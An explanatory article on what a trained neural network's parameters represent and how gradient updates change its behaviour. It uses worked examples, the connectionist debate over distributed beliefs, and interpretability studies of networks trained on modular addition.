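# What the parameters of a trained neural network represent, and how gradient updates change its behaviour

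## What a parameter is and what one training step does

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or codes for the words of a sentence. Its outputs are also numbers, which people interpret as an answer, such as a label for the photograph or a probability for each possible next word. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the connections on many examples until the answers are mostly right, without anyone writing rules for getting from input to output. The resulting connection values are the network's parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek (2026), has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are used to process any one token (a word or piece of a word).

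The idea that a network's knowledge lies in its parameters predates language models. Connectionists, who model mental abilities with neural networks, hold that information is stored non-symbolically in the connection strengths (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Connectionism*). Anyone with a copy of a network can read its parameters, but it is much harder to say what a given one is for or what a change in it did. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight and gradient of a training run, and that the obstacle to understanding is the complexity of the interactions.

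### Parameters and activations

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The weights and bias are parameters, and the result is the unit's activation. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a unit using ReLU has weights 2 and −1 and bias 0.5. Inputs of 3 and 1 give an activation of 5.5, while inputs of 1 and 3 give a sum of −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. The activation changed with the inputs while the parameters stayed the same. The units in each layer repeat this arithmetic until the last layer produces the output. The whole computation is called the forward pass.

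Researchers experiment on both parameters and activations. In an ablation, they remove part of the network or set it to zero, then run the network again to see what depended on that part. They can also leave every parameter unchanged and add a chosen direction to the activations partway through the forward pass. The direction is called a steering vector if adding it shifts the network's behaviour towards some trait, such as flattery. Adding the same vector on every input has exactly the same effect as changing the biases at that point, so the distinction between parameters and activations is less sharp here than it seems.

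### One step by hand

Training needs a single number, called the loss, that measures how wrong the output is. For a network that predicts a quantity, a common loss is ½(f − target)², where f is the output. For a language model, the loss is normally the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is about 1.39 if that probability was 25% and 0.69 if it was 50%.

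The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. Computing all the slopes costs about as much as evaluating the function once, as Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, note, which is a large part of why the method is practical at all. The standard procedure for this, backpropagation, works backwards from the output layer. A gradient update then moves every parameter a little against its slope:

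new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient of the loss

The factor η is the learning rate, a small number that the experimenter chooses.

Suppose a model has two weights and computes f = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The weights start at w = (0.5, 0.5), and the model trains on one example, the input (1, 1) with target 2. The forward pass gives f = 1, so the error f − target is −1 and the loss is 0.5. The slope of the loss for each weight is the error times that weight's input, so the gradient is (−1, −1). With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become (0.6, 0.6). The output on (1, 1) is now 1.2, and the loss has fallen to 0.32.

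The same step also had effects on inputs that were not in the training data:

| Input | Output before | Output after | Inner product with (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1 |

In the row for (1, −1), the step changed both weights that the output depends on, but the output stayed at 0 because the two changes cancelled. A list of the weights that changed would therefore be a poor guide to which of the network's behaviours changed.

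### The first-order rule

The last column of the table predicts the changes exactly: each is 0.1 times the inner product. The reason carries over to networks of any size. Write ∇f(x) for the gradient of the *output* at input x, that is, how fast the output there would change with each parameter. By the chain rule, the gradient of the squared loss on a training example x is (f(x) − target) × ∇f(x), and the update moves the parameters by −η times that. A small move of the parameters changes the output at some other input x′ by approximately the inner product of ∇f(x′) with the move. Put together:

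change in f(x′) ≈ −η × (f(x) − target) × K(x′, x), where K(x′, x) = ∇f(x′)·∇f(x)

So the spillover from x to x′ depends on how much the outputs at the two inputs respond to the same parameters in the same direction. If K is positive, the output at x′ moves in the same direction as the output at x; if K is negative, it moves in the opposite direction; and if K is zero, it doesn't change to first order. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named K in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, and the name is often shortened to the tangent kernel. In the two-weight network, ∇f(x) is just x, which is why K was the inner product of the inputs and the rule was exact.

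In a deeper network the rule is an approximation, because the output gradients depend on the parameters and so K changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that, under their scaling of the weights, K stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers, which makes the whole course of training mathematically tractable. But in that limit the internal activations hardly change, and as Simon and colleagues observe, such a network lacks ordinary networks' ability to build new features out of the data. A fixed K is therefore a bad model of how a network acquires its abilities from scratch. It may be a good model of small adjustments to a network that already works. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning of language models is close to linear in the parameters, and a related formula tracks how training on one answer shifts a model's probabilities for others.

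Spillover becomes hard to avoid under superposition, where a network stores more features or computations than it has neurons or dimensions, so that they share weights. For example, three features can share two neurons if their directions in the plane are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active, a readout along its own direction gives 1, and a readout along either of the others gives −½, the inner product of the two directions. A ReLU can set the negative readouts to zero, so the arrangement works as long as the features seldom occur together. But if a single linear output reads the two neurons, a gradient step that raises that output by 0.2 for one feature lowers it by 0.1 for each of the other two.

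### Optimizers

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples, takes the step shown above, and repeats with the next batch. Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. The learning rate (they suggest 0.001 as a default) then roughly bounds the size of each step, and multiplying every gradient by a hundred leaves the steps unchanged.

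This changes how much training on one example affects the output on another. Suppose the two-weight network, again starting at (0.5, 0.5), trains on the input (1, 0.01) with an error of −1 and a learning rate of 0.1. SGD moves the weights by 0.1 and 0.001, in proportion to their gradients. Adam's first step moves both by 0.1, because it divides each gradient by its own magnitude. The output on (0, 1) rises from 0.5 to 0.501 under SGD and to 0.6 under Adam, a change a hundred times larger. The first-order rule still holds, but the inner product must include Adam's rescaling of each parameter. That rescaling depends partly on earlier batches, because Adam's running averages carry over from them.

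DeepSeek introduced a newer optimizer, Muon, for its V4 models. Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole and evens out the strength of the update across directions. DeepSeek says this made training faster and more stable.

### How a language model gets its parameters

A current language model goes through several rounds of such updates. In pretraining it learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro processed 33 trillion tokens, and the later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, according to DeepSeek (2026), processed 45 trillion tokens of text and images. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are examples of the responses developers want, and the loss is usually the same next-token loss. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a reward model or an automatic check scores them, and the updates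 make high-scoring responses more probable. DeepSeek trained separate V4 specialists for mathematics, coding and other domains in this way, then trained a single model to imitate them all. All these stages use gradients to change the parameters, and they differ mainly in where the error signal comes from.

Suppose a layer multiplies its incoming activations a by a weight matrix W, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the result. For one token, the gradient for W is the product of g as a column and a as a row, which is a rank-one matrix. Multiplying this matrix by another activation vector a′ gives g scaled by the inner product of a and a′, so the result is zero when a′ is perpendicular to a. This is the first-order rule applied within a single layer. A training text contributes one such matrix for each token, and a batch adds up thousands of them.

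Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, builds this shape into fine-tuning. It freezes the original matrix W and trains only an addition to it, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one, which is a sum of a few rank-one matrices. A full update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 adjustable numbers, while a LoRA addition of rank 8 has 65,536. People usually use LoRA to save memory, but the restriction can also protect what the model has already learned. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model with a different optimizer from the one used in pretraining gave worse results, apparently because the mismatched updates disrupted pretrained knowledge. When updates were confined to LoRA, Muon did about as well as Adam on a model pretrained with Adam.

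### Different parameters, same function

It is tempting to treat the parameters as a description of what the network does. They are more than that, because many different settings compute exactly the same function. The smallest example has one hidden unit:

f(x) = v·relu(u·x), with u and v positive

For positive x this is uvx, and for negative x it is 0. The output depends only on the product of the two weights, so (u, v) = (2, 3) and (u, v) = (1, 6) give identical outputs on every input.

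One training step can distinguish the two networks, even though both output 6 at x = 1. At that input, the output changes with u at the rate v and with v at the rate u, so the tangent kernel of the input with itself is u² + v², which is 13 for the first pair and 37 for the second. When each network takes one step towards a target of 7 with a learning rate of 0.01, the first network's output moves to about 6.13 and the second's to about 6.37, as the kernels predict. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first network's output rises to 7.36 and its loss falls from 0.5 to 0.06, while the second's overshoots much further, to 9.76, and its loss rises to 3.8. The parameters therefore determine both what a network does now and how it will respond to further training, but its outputs show only what it does now.

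Full-sized networks show the same effect. In *Path-SGD*, Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) trained image classifiers with two hidden layers of 4,000 units. Before training, they picked 2,000 units at random, multiplied each one's incoming weights by a random factor, typically around ten, and divided its outgoing weights by the same factor. This left the network's function unchanged, but SGD did far worse from the rescaled weights than from the original ones, in many cases so badly that the error curves left the plotted range. Their own optimizer, which corrects for the scale of the weights, produced the same curve from either start, so the poor results came from combining SGD with the rescaled weights.

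The relative scale of a unit's input and output weights can also determine which unit learns a feature. In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, Wang (2026) started eight units with identical contributions and trained them together to match a single target unit. When all eight had the same balance of input and output weights, they shared the learned feature equally. When one unit had a large output weight relative to its input weights and the other seven had the opposite imbalance, that one unit learned the feature and the others' contributions shrank to nothing. The final predictions were the same in both cases. Wang's proof covers an idealized case with Gaussian inputs and one feature, but in experiments with two competing features, changing scale alone also changed which units learned which feature.

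Rescaling is one of several ways to change a network's parameters without changing the function it computes. Another is to reorder the hidden units of a layer, together with their connections. Ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes a third way, which applies to attention, the part of a language model that compares positions in a text. An invertible change to the query matrix can be undone by a matching change to the key matrix, because the comparison uses only their product. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes two more ways, which are to duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or to insert a unit with any incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.

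These last two affect how to interpret ablation. If a single unit carries a function, deleting it removes the function, but if two copies share the function, deleting one removes only half of their contribution. Deleting a unit with zero outgoing weights changes nothing, even though the unit may be active on many inputs. Like ablation results, activations can differ between networks that compute the same function. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) built small ReLU networks that compute exactly the same function, yet a standard measure of which inputs produce similar activations gave nearly uncorrelated results for them. Other pairs of networks computed different functions but gave similar results on that measure.

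The weights can still be interpreted, because some combinations of them, like the product uv, are the same in every equivalent network. Theiss and colleagues also prove, for networks with one hidden layer, that under certain conditions choosing the equivalent network with the smallest weights removes the ambiguity, and features then count in proportion to what they contribute to the function. In the one-unit example, that choice is u = v ≈ 2.45, with a kernel of 12. Training for long enough with a slight penalty on large weights pushes the network toward these smallest weights, so networks trained in practice may be less arbitrary than the full set of equivalent networks suggests, though how much less has to be checked in each network.

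Three questions therefore arise for any trained network, whatever its size or age, and recur in every case below. The first is what its weights represent. The second is what an update changed in the weights and in the behaviour, including behaviour that the training examples did not cover. The third is whether describing the parameters explains the behaviour, on a defensible account of explanation, or only records that something changed.

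## A network trained on sixteen sentences: do weights hold separate beliefs?

In an overview of connectionist models, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky (1988) wrote that the weights are "usually regarded as encoding the system's knowledge". This could mean any of three things. The weights may simply store information, so that changing them changes which answers the network gets right. They may represent, meaning that they stand for something in the world and that this helps explain why the network succeeds. Or they may contain a separate representation for each thing learned, so that someone could find or delete one without affecting the rest. Information can be stored without being separable, just as the total on a restaurant bill carries information about the price of every dish but has no digit that corresponds to a particular dish.

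Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that if human memory stores facts roughly the way a total stores the prices added to make it, people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense. They based their argument on a network small enough to describe completely.

### The two networks

Network A has 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit, for a total of 73 parameters including biases. Its inputs are sentences such as "Dogs have fur", each written as sixteen ones and zeros. The first eight digits stand for the animal (11000011 for dogs, 11001100 for cats, 11110000 for fish) and the last eight for the property. Ramsey and colleagues trained the network by backpropagation on ten true sentences and six false ones, until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. A dash in the table marks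 a combination they left out of training.

| Property | Code | Dogs | Cats | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 00001111 | true | true | – |
| paws | 00110011 | true | true | – |
| legs | 00111100 | true | – | false |
| fleas | 00111111 | true | true | false |
| scales | 00110000 | false | – | true |
| fins | 00001100 | false | false | true |
| gills | 00000011 | – | false | true |

The trained network also gave the right answer to two sentences it had never processed, "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false).

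The weights clearly store information here. An untrained copy has the same units and connections but does no better than chance, so the difference must lie in the parameters. Scrambling the trained weights lowers the accuracy, and restoring them brings it back.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same sixteen sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from those of Network A in many places, and no particular group of differences corresponded to the new sentence.

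### From scattered weights to missing beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues start from the way people ordinarily explain each other's behaviour, which they say treats beliefs as "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states that play a causal role" in producing behaviour and other beliefs. They call this propositional modularity. Beliefs are discrete in that a person can lose one without losing others. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs are interpretable in that each has its effects because of what it is about.

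An example illustrates the causal part. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler claim that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. On the common-sense view, one of these is what happened, and Clouseau could hold both beliefs even if only one of them led him to the conclusion.

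Ramsey and colleagues argue that Network A has no separately stored beliefs that could be inactive while it produces an answer. Many weights, biases and hidden units contribute to every answer, and each of them contributes to many answers, so it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur played a part when the network classified "Cats have fur". If the best theory of human memory turns out to be a network of this kind, they argue, nothing in the theory will correspond to a belief. We would then have to conclude that beliefs don't exist, as chemists did with phlogiston, the substance they once thought burning things gave off.

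Psychologists treat people who believe that dogs have fur as a group they can generalize about. Training on a few more or fewer sentences produces endless other networks that all store this fact. Ramsey and colleagues also argue that these networks share no feature that can be described in connectionist terms and used in a general law.

The conclusion applies only if the network spreads its information widely, its hidden units have no natural meaning as symbols, and its builders offer it as a theory of thinking and not merely of the hardware that thinking runs on. Ramsey and colleagues take no position on whether human memory is like this, and say that a reader who finds the conclusion absurd may treat the argument as a case against connectionism.

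Ramsey and colleagues also anticipated two attempts to locate beliefs outside the weights. The first identifies the belief that dogs have fur with the pattern of hidden activations that the sentence produces. But an activation pattern lasts only as long as its input, while a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. The second identifies the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce that pattern. They answer that the dispositions behind different patterns are inseparable, so one can't be active while another is idle.

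### What the sentence codes reveal

The two networks' weights may differ partly because of different random starting weights, rather than only because of the extra sentence. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, so training twice on the same sixteen sentences from different starting weights would also produce weights that differ throughout. Ramsey and colleagues report only that they trained Network B in the same way as Network A. To isolate the effect of the extra sentence, Network B would have to start from the same initial weights as Network A, or continue training from Network A's final weights.

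Even then the change would be spread out. "Fish have eggs" has the code 11110000 11001000, with seven active inputs. A single gradient step on it from Network A can change 37 of the 73 parameters (the 28 weights leading from those inputs and the nine parameters further on). Input units 1 and 2 are on for all three animals, so the step also changes weights that every other sentence uses.

Critics said this failed to match how people learn, which is one fact at a time. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1987), commenting on Smolensky, observed that someone who learns a fact about pronouncing Chinese names can use it immediately when reading aloud, surely without adjusting thousands of connections at once.

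But one can add the new sentence to Network A without affecting the old ones by setting some weights directly instead of using gradient descent. Input units 9 and 10 are off in all sixteen training sentences and on in "Fish have eggs". The eight weights leading from those units had a slope of zero throughout training, so backpropagation never changed them. For each hidden unit, one can set the two weights from these inputs so that the unit receives the same total on "Fish have eggs" as on "Dogs have fur". The network then gives both sentences the same output, above 0.9. Its outputs for the original sixteen stay the same because the edited weights are multiplied by zero there. Restoring the old values undoes only this edit, much as Henry forgot only about the keys.

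Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a network like theirs might contain a hidden, discrete code and that discovering one would seriously undermine their argument, but they left critics to find it. The eight-weight edit is not quite such a discovery. It works because the seventeenth code happens to use two spare inputs, and a network that gives a fact its own weights falls outside the class they were describing. The edit does show that scattered weight differences after retraining do not prove that the network had to store the fact in a scattered way.

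The codes also cast doubt on whether there were sixteen separate items to store, because a single rule gives all sixteen answers. In the table, every property true of dogs and cats has four or six ones in its code, and every property true of fish has two. A sentence is therefore true if the animal is a fish and the property's code has two ones, or if the animal is not a fish and the code has four or more. Two hidden units are enough to compute this rule, one for each half. The rule also gives the correct answer for all five combinations left out of training, including the two that Ramsey and colleagues tested.

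To test whether Network A learned this rule or something messier, one could give it an invented property such as 00100100, which the rule makes true of fish and false of dogs. If the network did learn the rule, there is an uninteresting reason why no part of it stands for "Dogs have fur": it never stored that sentence as an item. Similarly, a person can tell that 5,318 is even without having memorised that fact.

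### Whether a scattered belief can be a cause

In *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) point out a hidden assumption in the argument: if the connections encoding one representation are active, everything else the same connections encode is active too. They offer a network as a counterexample. Any such example has to make the same thing both discrete and spread out, which is difficult. The eight-weight edit doesn't do this, because the part that one can add and remove belongs to only one sentence.

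The two-weight network used earlier to illustrate a training step is a better counterexample. Any setting of its weights is a sum of two components, p × (1, 1) and q × (1, −1). The output is 2p on the input (1, 1) and 2q on the input (1, −1). Both weights contribute to both outputs, but changing p changes only the first. On the input (1, 1), the q component contributes nothing, so the network uses one stored item without using the other, even though the same two weights hold both. Shared weights therefore do not imply shared activity, at least as a general principle.

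This example is still far from showing that Network A stores its sentences separably. The separation is perfect only because the two inputs are perpendicular, and no two sentence codes are perpendicular, since all of them have units 1 and 2 switched on. But the example does show that a separable representation can be a direction in the space of all weights rather than a group of weights. A list of what each individual weight does would not reveal such a direction.

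Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objects to a different step, the inference that a belief has no effects if no discrete part of the network corresponds to it. Causes described by one science often look arbitrary in the terms of a more basic one. Geneticists can truly say that a gene causes sickle-cell anaemia even if the chemical structure that realises the gene plays no distinct role in the laws of biochemistry. On Egan's "minimalist" view, the common-sense idea of belief requires only that beliefs are inner causes that are about things, not that brains or networks realise them in any particular way. Children of six or seven explain behaviour well in terms of beliefs without having any opinion about how beliefs are realised. On this view, showing that there are no beliefs would take something like the discovery that Martian scientists operate people by remote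 control.

That seems a good defence of beliefs, but it works by denying that having beliefs depends on how the weights are laid out. If Egan is right, inspecting a network's weights could hardly ever refute the claim that it has beliefs, and could do little to support it. Whether the weights contain separable parts is still a question about networks. Stich himself came to doubt the last step of the original argument. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, he grants that common sense may be badly wrong about beliefs but denies that beliefs therefore don't exist, because there is no settled account of how wrong a theory must be before its terms refer to nothing.

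The same article discusses the philosopher Andy Clark's proposal for identifying active beliefs without locating them. He proposes that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. A belief that there has been a car crash explains a call to the emergency services, while a belief that cats have fur doesn't. Stich replies with the Clouseau example. Suppose Clouseau reached his conclusion from his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so the test wrongly implies that the train belief played no part. Ablation experiments on networks have the same weakness when a second part can take over from the one removed. It helps to also measure what each component contributes during the episode itself, as with p and q above.

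Martin Davies, whose argument Egan quotes and answers, set a condition on concepts and rules, whereas Ramsey and colleagues had set one on single beliefs. Someone who infers that Oscar is unmarried because he is a bachelor, and infers the same about Elmer, uses the same mastery of the concept both times. Davies thought this required a single inner state that explains all inferences of that pattern. He applied the idea to tacit knowledge, such as speakers' knowledge of grammatical rules they cannot state. In his view, someone tacitly knows a rule only if one causal mechanism produces all the answers the rule would give, so giving those answers is not enough.

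One can test this condition. In a network that computes the fish rule with two hidden units, disabling the unit for dogs and cats would switch the network's answers on all seven true sentences about them from true to false, and leave its answers about fish unchanged. No single deletion from a lookup table with the same answers would do that. Davies doubted that distributed networks meet the condition. Smolensky had conceded that the activation patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a jar have only a family resemblance, with no common part that represents the coffee. Davies concluded that if people are such networks, they are not thinkers in the ordinary sense. Egan replies, as before, that common sense leads us to expect some shared capacity behind the inferences, but not any particular way for a brain to realise it.

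To show that weights contain a separable representation of a fact, an experimenter would need to find a component whose removal destroys that fact and whatever depends on it, but leaves the rest intact. The component should also contribute when the network uses the fact, and only then. Researchers have tried to meet this standard in much larger networks by rewriting single facts in language models and by splitting the models' weights into parts.

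### Whether weights represent anything at all

Weights could represent something even if they don't hold separate beliefs, but some philosophers deny that they represent anything. William Ramsey argued in 1997 that in a conventional program a particular rule drives a particular step, whereas a network stores all its know-how together across all its weights, so nothing is gained by calling the weights representations. It is also unclear what the weights of Network A could be about. If the experimenters had assigned the code 11000011 to wolves instead of dogs, the same weights would classify sentences about wolves with the same accuracy, because only the experimenters' code links the weights to dogs.

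O'Brien and Opie (2005), in *How do Connectionist Networks Compute?*, accept Ramsey's challenge and answer it by appealing to structural resemblance. A column of mercury can represent temperature because differences in its length mirror differences in temperature, although the column need not share any property with the weather. O'Brien and Opie looked for a similar mirroring in networks that sort colours. Each input measures how much light a coloured card reflects at 61 wavelengths between 400 and 700 nanometres, so the inputs are not arbitrary codes.

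They first trained 20 such networks and compared the hidden-layer weights of all 190 pairs. The correlations scattered around zero. This is less surprising given that reordering the hidden units is enough to destroy such a correlation. They then trained networks with three hidden units on about 25 spectra each of red, green and blue, and plotted the 61 weights leading into each hidden unit. In their printed example, one unit's weights follow the shape of the average red spectrum, another's the average green and the third's the average blue.

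The resemblance also plays the kind of explanatory role that Ramsey had thought was missing. A hidden unit's weighted sum is large when the input has the same shape as the weights. With three wavelengths instead of 61, weights of (0.1, 0.2, 0.9) give 0.75 for a reddish input of (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and only 0.26 for a greenish one of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The unit responds more strongly to the reddish input because its weights have a similar shape.

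Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, tested whether the result holds more widely, using the same data with five colours. In two networks with five hidden units, one unit for each colour, some of the weight patterns resembled an average spectrum and others did not. Networks with two, three, four or 25 hidden units showed no clear resemblance. Townsend suggests that the average spectra may be mixed in complicated ways across several units.

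The training rule gives a reason to expect mixtures. Each step of backpropagation adds a multiple of the current input to a hidden unit's incoming weights, so the trained weights are the starting weights plus a weighted sum of training spectra. That sum may be close to the average spectrum for one colour if the network has one hidden unit per colour, but the rule gives no reason to expect this with fewer units or many more. Because weights will resemble some blend of their training inputs whatever the network has learned, resemblance alone is weak evidence of representation. A useful control would be to train the same network on the same spectra with the colour labels shuffled. If its weights looked just as much like spectra, the resemblance would come from the inputs and not the task. The evidence would be stronger if the resemblance changed with the task, appeared in networks of different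 sizes, and predicted which errors the network makes when someone distorts the weights.

Townsend found more regular results in the hidden activations. Colour networks with different configurations arranged the categories in nearly the same way relative to one another, and the arrangement matched an independent description of how the colours are related. This fits an alternative view, which Shea (2003) defends in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, that a network's representations are clusters of activation patterns. However, Shea attaches no importance to the distances between clusters, which are what Townsend found to be stable. On this view, the weights produce representations but need not be representations themselves.

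This regularity also counts against the claim that networks storing the same facts have nothing in common that connectionist theory can describe, since the theory does describe distances between activation patterns. However, Townsend's face-recognition networks showed a consistent arrangement of the faces only when they had 80 hidden units. Those with 5 to 25 hidden units classified the faces accurately but showed no consistent arrangement.

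## A network that learned modular addition: an algorithm read from the weights

It is unclear whether Ramsey and colleagues' network learned the rule behind its sixteen sentences. Researchers have come much closer to an answer for a larger network that learned modular addition, because they could read most of its method from the weights. Modular addition means adding two whole numbers, dividing by a fixed number p and keeping the remainder. On a 12-hour clock, for example, p is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

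### Memorizing first, generalizing later

A network can memorize the sums in its training set or learn a method that also works for other sums. The inputs contain no clue to a method, because each number is encoded as an arbitrary symbol. The code for 4 is no closer to the code for 5 than to the code for 90.

Some networks memorize their training examples first and learn a general method much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on half of the table for division modulo 97. Within 1,000 steps it answered the training examples almost perfectly. On the other half of the table it barely improved until about step 100,000, and it needed nearly a million steps to reach similar accuracy. They named this late generalization grokking. It typically happens when the training set is only just large enough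 for the network to generalize, whereas with more data, accuracy on training and unseen examples rises together.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. Their main example is a one-layer transformer with roughly 227,000 parameters, trained on addition modulo p = 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using the full training set at every step. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around step 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

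### Addition as rotation

The algorithm treats numbers as angles. The embedding matrix, which holds the network's learned code for each number, turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/p, and the whole number k is the frequency, the number of turns around the circle in counting from 0 to p. The later layers then combine the coordinates using two identities from school trigonometry:

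cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This gives the point at the sum of the two angles. A full turn leads back to the start of the circle, which takes care of the remainder. Finally, the output weights give each candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the output weights can contain them.

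Suppose p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4. The sum is 7, so the answer is 2. With k = 1, each unit is 72 degrees, which puts 3 at 216 degrees, or (−0.81, −0.59), and 4 at 288 degrees, or (0.31, −0.95). The identities give (−0.81, 0.59), which is the point for 2, at 144 degrees. The scores are:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
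| Score with k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Either frequency alone gives the right answer a lead of 0.69 over the nearest wrong answers. Those wrong answers differ between the two frequencies, so adding the scores widens the lead to 2.5. Combining frequencies matters much more for p = 113, where a single frequency gives the right answer a lead of only about 0.0015. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

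### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Random weights would contain all 56 possible frequencies in similar amounts. Nanda and colleagues found that only six frequencies are strong in the trained embedding matrix, and that the later layers use five of them. The matrix that maps the neurons to the answers is almost entirely a combination of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's size.

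Each of these ten waves corresponds to one direction in the neurons' activations. If this interpretation is right, activity along the direction for cos(w₁₄c) should vary with the inputs as cos(w₁₄(a + b)) does. The measured activity was mainly 44.6 cos(w₁₄a)cos(w₁₄b) − 43.6 sin(w₁₄a)sin(w₁₄b), which by the first identity above is very nearly 44 cos(w₁₄(a + b)). Formulas of this kind accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation along each of the ten directions.

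A network could contain such waves without using them, so Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not. Removing everything except the five frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so the rest of the scores had slightly hurt performance. The strongest evidence came from ablating the neurons' activations. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

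The components that Nanda and colleagues found are separable, but none represents an individual sum. Every frequency contributes to every answer, so deleting one frequency could not remove only the fact that 3 + 4 = 7. The network stores a method for adding, and because this one mechanism produces every answer, the network also comes close to meeting Davies's condition for tacit knowledge.

This network is easier to read than most because it is small enough for researchers to run every possible input, and they knew in advance both the exact rule and that waves are a natural way to express it. Even so, the analysis took a lot of manual work. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that for many large tasks nobody knows the exact rule, which makes it hard to tell a reusable mechanism from a set of lucky correlations. Still, full-sized models show signs of similar mechanisms. *A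 Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B uses a single addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours.

### The clock and the pizza

Networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with p = 59 and described two algorithms. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock. The other, the pizza, averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles.

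In the example with p = 5 and k = 1, the average of the points for 3 and 4 lies at 252 degrees, 0.81 from the centre. The numbers 0 and 2 also sum to 2 modulo 5, and their average lies at 72 degrees, 0.31 from the centre. The two averages lie on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides of it. All pairs with the same sum share a line, so a network can find the answer by finding the line. Each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the pizza.

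To ignore which side of the centre a point is on, a network needs only absolute values, and two ReLUs can compute one, since |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x). The clock has to multiply a coordinate of one input by a coordinate of the other, which attention can do. The pizza's simplicity has a cost, because its score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks as a and b get further apart on the circle. On a clock face, the average of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, so the pizza algorithm gives the same result for a sum of 8 as for a sum of 10. Other frequencies can compensate. With p = 5, the factor for 0 and 2 is 0.31 at frequency k = 1 but 0.81 at k = 2.

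Zhong and colleagues found the pizza algorithm in a transformer whose attention they held constant. Its score for the correct answer depended strongly on a − b, much more than a standard transformer's did. When they reduced the constant-attention model's embeddings to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. They also trained networks at settings ranging from constant to learned attention, and the algorithm changed rather sharply from pizza to clock along that range. In wider networks, the change occurred closer to learned attention. However, only about a third of their one-layer networks had clearly circular embeddings, and Zhong and colleagues left the rest for later study.

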